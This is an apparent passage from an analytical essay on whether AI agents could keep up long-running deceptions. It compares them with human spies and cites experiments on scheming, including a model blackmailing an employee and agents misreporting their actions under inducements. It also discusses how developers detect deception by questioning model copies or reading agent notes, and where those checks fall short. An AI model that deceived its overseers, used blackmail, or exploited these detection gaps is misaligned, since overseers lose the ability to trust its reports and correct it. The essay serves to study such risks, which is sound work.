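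A model can make more mistakes on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. The experiment did not involve lying, and larger models may do better, but an agent that has to get a long story right in one go might face the same problem.

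Averaging can remove some of the randomness. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. They point out that this is impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. For example, an agent can compare ten drafts of an email only before it sends one.

### Role-play or intent?

Nearly all the evidence about deceptive agents comes from invented scenarios. *Lessons from a Chimp* objects that researchers often tell a model to play an assistant with a certain goal, make unethical conduct the easiest way to achieve it, and then treat the result as evidence of the model's own goals. In a well-known study in which a model blackmailed an employee, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. A model that behaves badly in an assigned role may still be honest outside it.

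Results from experiments on scheming may also seem worrying partly because of their alarming cover stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a hypothetical model that has instructions to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered between them, yet many experiments on scheming have the same structure, with shutdown or sabotage in place of dessert.

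Newer studies address part of this criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* criticized the lack of control conditions, and both studies from October 2026 paired their test cases with versions without the pressure or inducement. Zhang and colleagues also avoided the question of intent by comparing what an agent reported with what it had done. The test in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks that an agent knows what a customer is entitled to, then gives it a reason to deny the entitlement.

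Checking what an agent knows is important because a false statement isn't always a lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents playing a game announced what they would do next, and 44 percent of the announcements were false even when the rules gave no permission to lie. Some of those agents may have changed their plans or lost track of them. Giving them a memory of their neighbors hardly affected the rate, but permission to lie raised it to 65 percent.

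Forgetting can look like lying. Agents misreported things in 31 percent of the neutral long tasks, perhaps partly because they lost track of facts that had changed. Forgetting can't easily explain the jump to 87 percent in the other version of the tasks, because both versions contained the same facts.

Role-play might explain it, since an inducement can also be a cue about which part to play. But when Xu, Yu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 between one and four inducements at once, its deception rate fell from 59 to 19 percent as they added more, and its refusals rose from 24 to 57 percent. This counts against the simplest form of the idea, because a model that acted out whatever the scenario invited should have deceived more. Perhaps the scenarios with more inducements looked more like a test, which would be a different kind of cue. The experiment covered only one model and added the inducements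 in a fixed order.

Of the argument's premises, the criticism mainly affects the one about motive. Undercover police officers were also playing a role, and they deceived activists for years, but their job and employer brought them back to the role every week. A model plays a role only while the text it is given sets up that role, so for the role to last, it would have to be stored in the model's notes or weights.

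### How machines differ from human deceivers

Ana Montes kept the same memories and much the same convictions from day to day, whereas an AI agent may start each session with only its weights and whatever text its software loads. Human motives are not always steady, since Klaus Fuchs wavered and Robert Hanssen stopped spying for years at a time. But a spy who loses his original motive still has to hide what he has done to avoid prison, so he tends to keep up the deception. It is unclear what would give a model a similar reason to continue.

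*Lessons from a Chimp* takes the point about continuity further, arguing that pretending means keeping a false identity alongside a true one, and that a model that can take on any number of roles may have no true one. That may be a good reason to avoid the word "pretending", but people might still end up deceived. Several people can keep up one false identity together, as North Korea's remote workers did with their American helpers. The comparison with a model may be limited, though, because each of those people had their own reasons for taking part.

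A developer can also question a model in ways that nobody could question Aldrich Ames, by starting many copies from the same point, asking them all the same thing and comparing the answers. The developer can automate hundreds of questions in an afternoon, enough to expose even a careful deceiver if each answer carried a separate risk of giving it away. But copies that read the same stored story or follow the same fixed rule should mostly agree, so repeating the question would reveal little more.

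Questions that the story doesn't cover should reveal more. Two copies of a model in separate sessions are like the pairs of liars who said they had eaten lunch together and then had to draw the restaurant. Each copy would have to invent the position of the door on its own. Their drawings might still match if the model has a strong habit of putting doors on the left, but human pairs could not rely on sharing such a habit.

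Another difference is that the company running an agent can read its notes, which seriously weakens premise 3 when that company is the audience. But the company can't rely on reading alone. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often an agent acted unsafely.

Failed human deceivers also far outnumber lasting ones, so Rocha is not a typical case. This doesn't affect the conclusion, which concerns only what is possible. If 5 percent of attempts lasted, about the share of ACFE's frauds that ran for more than five years, a thousand independent attempts would still produce about fifty long deceptions. But copies of one model are far from independent, because they share the same weaknesses. After engineers caught a few Volkswagens polluting on the road, the company soon had to answer for every car with the same software.

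A machine would have some advantages over a human deceiver. Unlike M, the Dutch double agent, software does not wear down under stress or need company. It can also store every word exactly. Garbo's 315 letters came to about 630,000 words, which might just fit into the million tokens that some current models can process at once.

Both advantages have limits. If long texts make a model less reliable, its performance can decline over a session, though starting a new session resets this. Exact records help only if the agent updates and consults them, and one model in the Hangman experiment usually failed when it had to decide for itself when to write notes.

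A machine can also have far more encounters than a person, and each one is a chance to slip. An agent that held 5,000 conversations a day would get as many chances in one day as the spy in the opening example got in twenty years. If it spoke to 5,000 strangers who never compared notes, most of its contradictions would probably go unnoticed, as Ames's three stories about his house did. But the agent would have to be far more consistent than Ames was if all the conversations were with one company that kept the transcripts.
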